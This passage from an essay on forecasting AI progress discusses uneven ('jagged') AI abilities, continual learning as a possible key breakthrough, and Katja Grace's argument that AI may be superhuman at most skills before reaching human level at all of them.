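Alternatively, one discovery might close many gaps at once. A system that learned from its own mistakes could find and practise its weak skills without developers building a training set for each one. Morris and colleagues mention this as an alternative to their own view. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that companies' efforts to train models in one office skill after another are a sign that the models still lack the basic ability to learn from experience. He also finds it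 very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability.

Patel's first point is stronger than the second. People often invent machines that do what they cannot do themselves, and a researcher can study learning without being good at it. Customers will also pay for office skills, so companies have an obvious reason to train models in them now, even if they expect a breakthrough in two years.

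If everything does depend on one discovery, extrapolating past scores will not show when that discovery will come. *Continual Learning* argues that general AI's arrival is impossible to predict because AI lacks lasting learning. That claim is too strong, since the methods for reducing forgetting give forecasters some evidence, but the lack of lasting learning is a good reason for wide margins of error.

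The discovery may also be several separate ones. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* suggests that "sample efficiency", the ability to learn from few examples, is a crude label for a mix of abilities. Learning to drive, spotting the rule in a puzzle and settling into a new job may have little in common. Models have since become very quick at learning the rules of small games without gaining the ability to retain them, which supports this suggestion.

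A more pessimistic view is that several hard problems remain and each needs its own breakthrough. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. For reliability and planning, this claim is hard to reconcile with agents' growing ability to finish long software tasks. It is more defensible for data efficiency.

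The practical difference between these views depends on whether the solutions are linked. Suppose each of six problems has an 80% chance of being solved by 2030. If one discovery would solve them all, the chance of solving all six by then is also 80%. If the problems are independent, it is only about 26%. Someone who puts the chance of solving all six at 80% must either be about 96% sure of each one or expect the solutions to be linked.

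Some unevenness could last indefinitely. Morris and colleagues think jaggedness will probably persist in AI, partly because Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that changes too small for people to notice could make a neural network misclassify a picture. Researchers have since reduced this weakness but not eliminated it. That is decent evidence that some non-human errors are hard to remove, though a system with a weakness that only deliberate attacks expose could still reach human level at ordinary tasks.

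### Superhuman at most things before human-level at all of them

If abilities reach human level on different dates, the date on which the last one arrives may not look like a moment of equality. Katja Grace and the research group AI Impacts have argued that by the time an AI is at least as good as people at everything, it will be far better than they are at most things. The argument has three premises:

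1. AI reaches human level at different abilities on different dates.
2. Each ability keeps improving after it passes human level.
3. The gaps between the dates are long compared with the time it takes to go from slightly better than people to much better.

Suppose an AI passes people at one of ten abilities each year, and each ability then gains one human standard deviation a year. When the tenth ability reaches human level, the other nine are one to nine standard deviations above it, and the average lead across all ten is 4.5. This AI is never roughly equal to a person, because by the time it is no longer worse at anything, it is vastly better at nearly everything. The jaggedness index *J* would understate this unevenness, since clipping scores at 3 standard deviations reduces *J* at that date from 2.9 to 1.0.

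Chess and mathematics fit the argument well. Chess programs passed the best human players in the 1990s and kept improving, and mathematical systems now prove results that experts had failed to prove, while AI's lasting memory remains close to zero. Morris and colleagues conclude that AI that excels in certain sectors could transform society long before it reaches a minimum human level in every skill.

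However, the second premise fails for some abilities. A system cannot read clocks much better than a careful adult, who already scores close to 100%. Much of common sense may have the same limit, since nobody can be much better than a sensible person at knowing, for example, that washing a car at a car wash requires taking the car there.

Weak abilities could also hold back the stronger ones that depend on them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose worst parts limit its power. If running a company for years requires lasting memory, an AI without it cannot become superhuman at running companies, however well it plans. Agency and lasting memory might then reach human level fairly close together, even if mathematics reached it a decade earlier. Grace's argument is therefore strongest for abilities that don't depend on others and have no natural ceiling.

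### Uneven compared with whom?

Every measure of jaggedness so far takes people as the standard. Morris and colleagues accept that the concept is "inherently anthropocentric", since AI looks jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from ours. Measured against a calculator, a mathematician would have a very uneven profile, because she can recognise a friend from behind but cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in her head. By this reasoning, a high *J* means that a system differs from people, not that it is defective, and there is no reason to expect more advanced systems to become less jagged.

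This objection is right about the index, but some failures look uneven from any point of view. A model can solve a word problem, then fail the same problem after someone adds a remark about the size of the kiwis. It can also fail to account for the car when the prompt is longer. In both cases we are comparing the model with itself, so even a being with quite different talents from ours would have reason to call it inconsistent.

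The objection also affects the forecasts. Developers have no reason to give AI a human profile for its own sake, but they do have a reason to fix weaknesses that stop a system from doing work people pay for. People designed most jobs around human abilities, so many of these weaknesses will be ones that ordinary employees don't have, such as forgetting last week's instructions. Weaknesses that don't interfere with such work could remain indefinitely.
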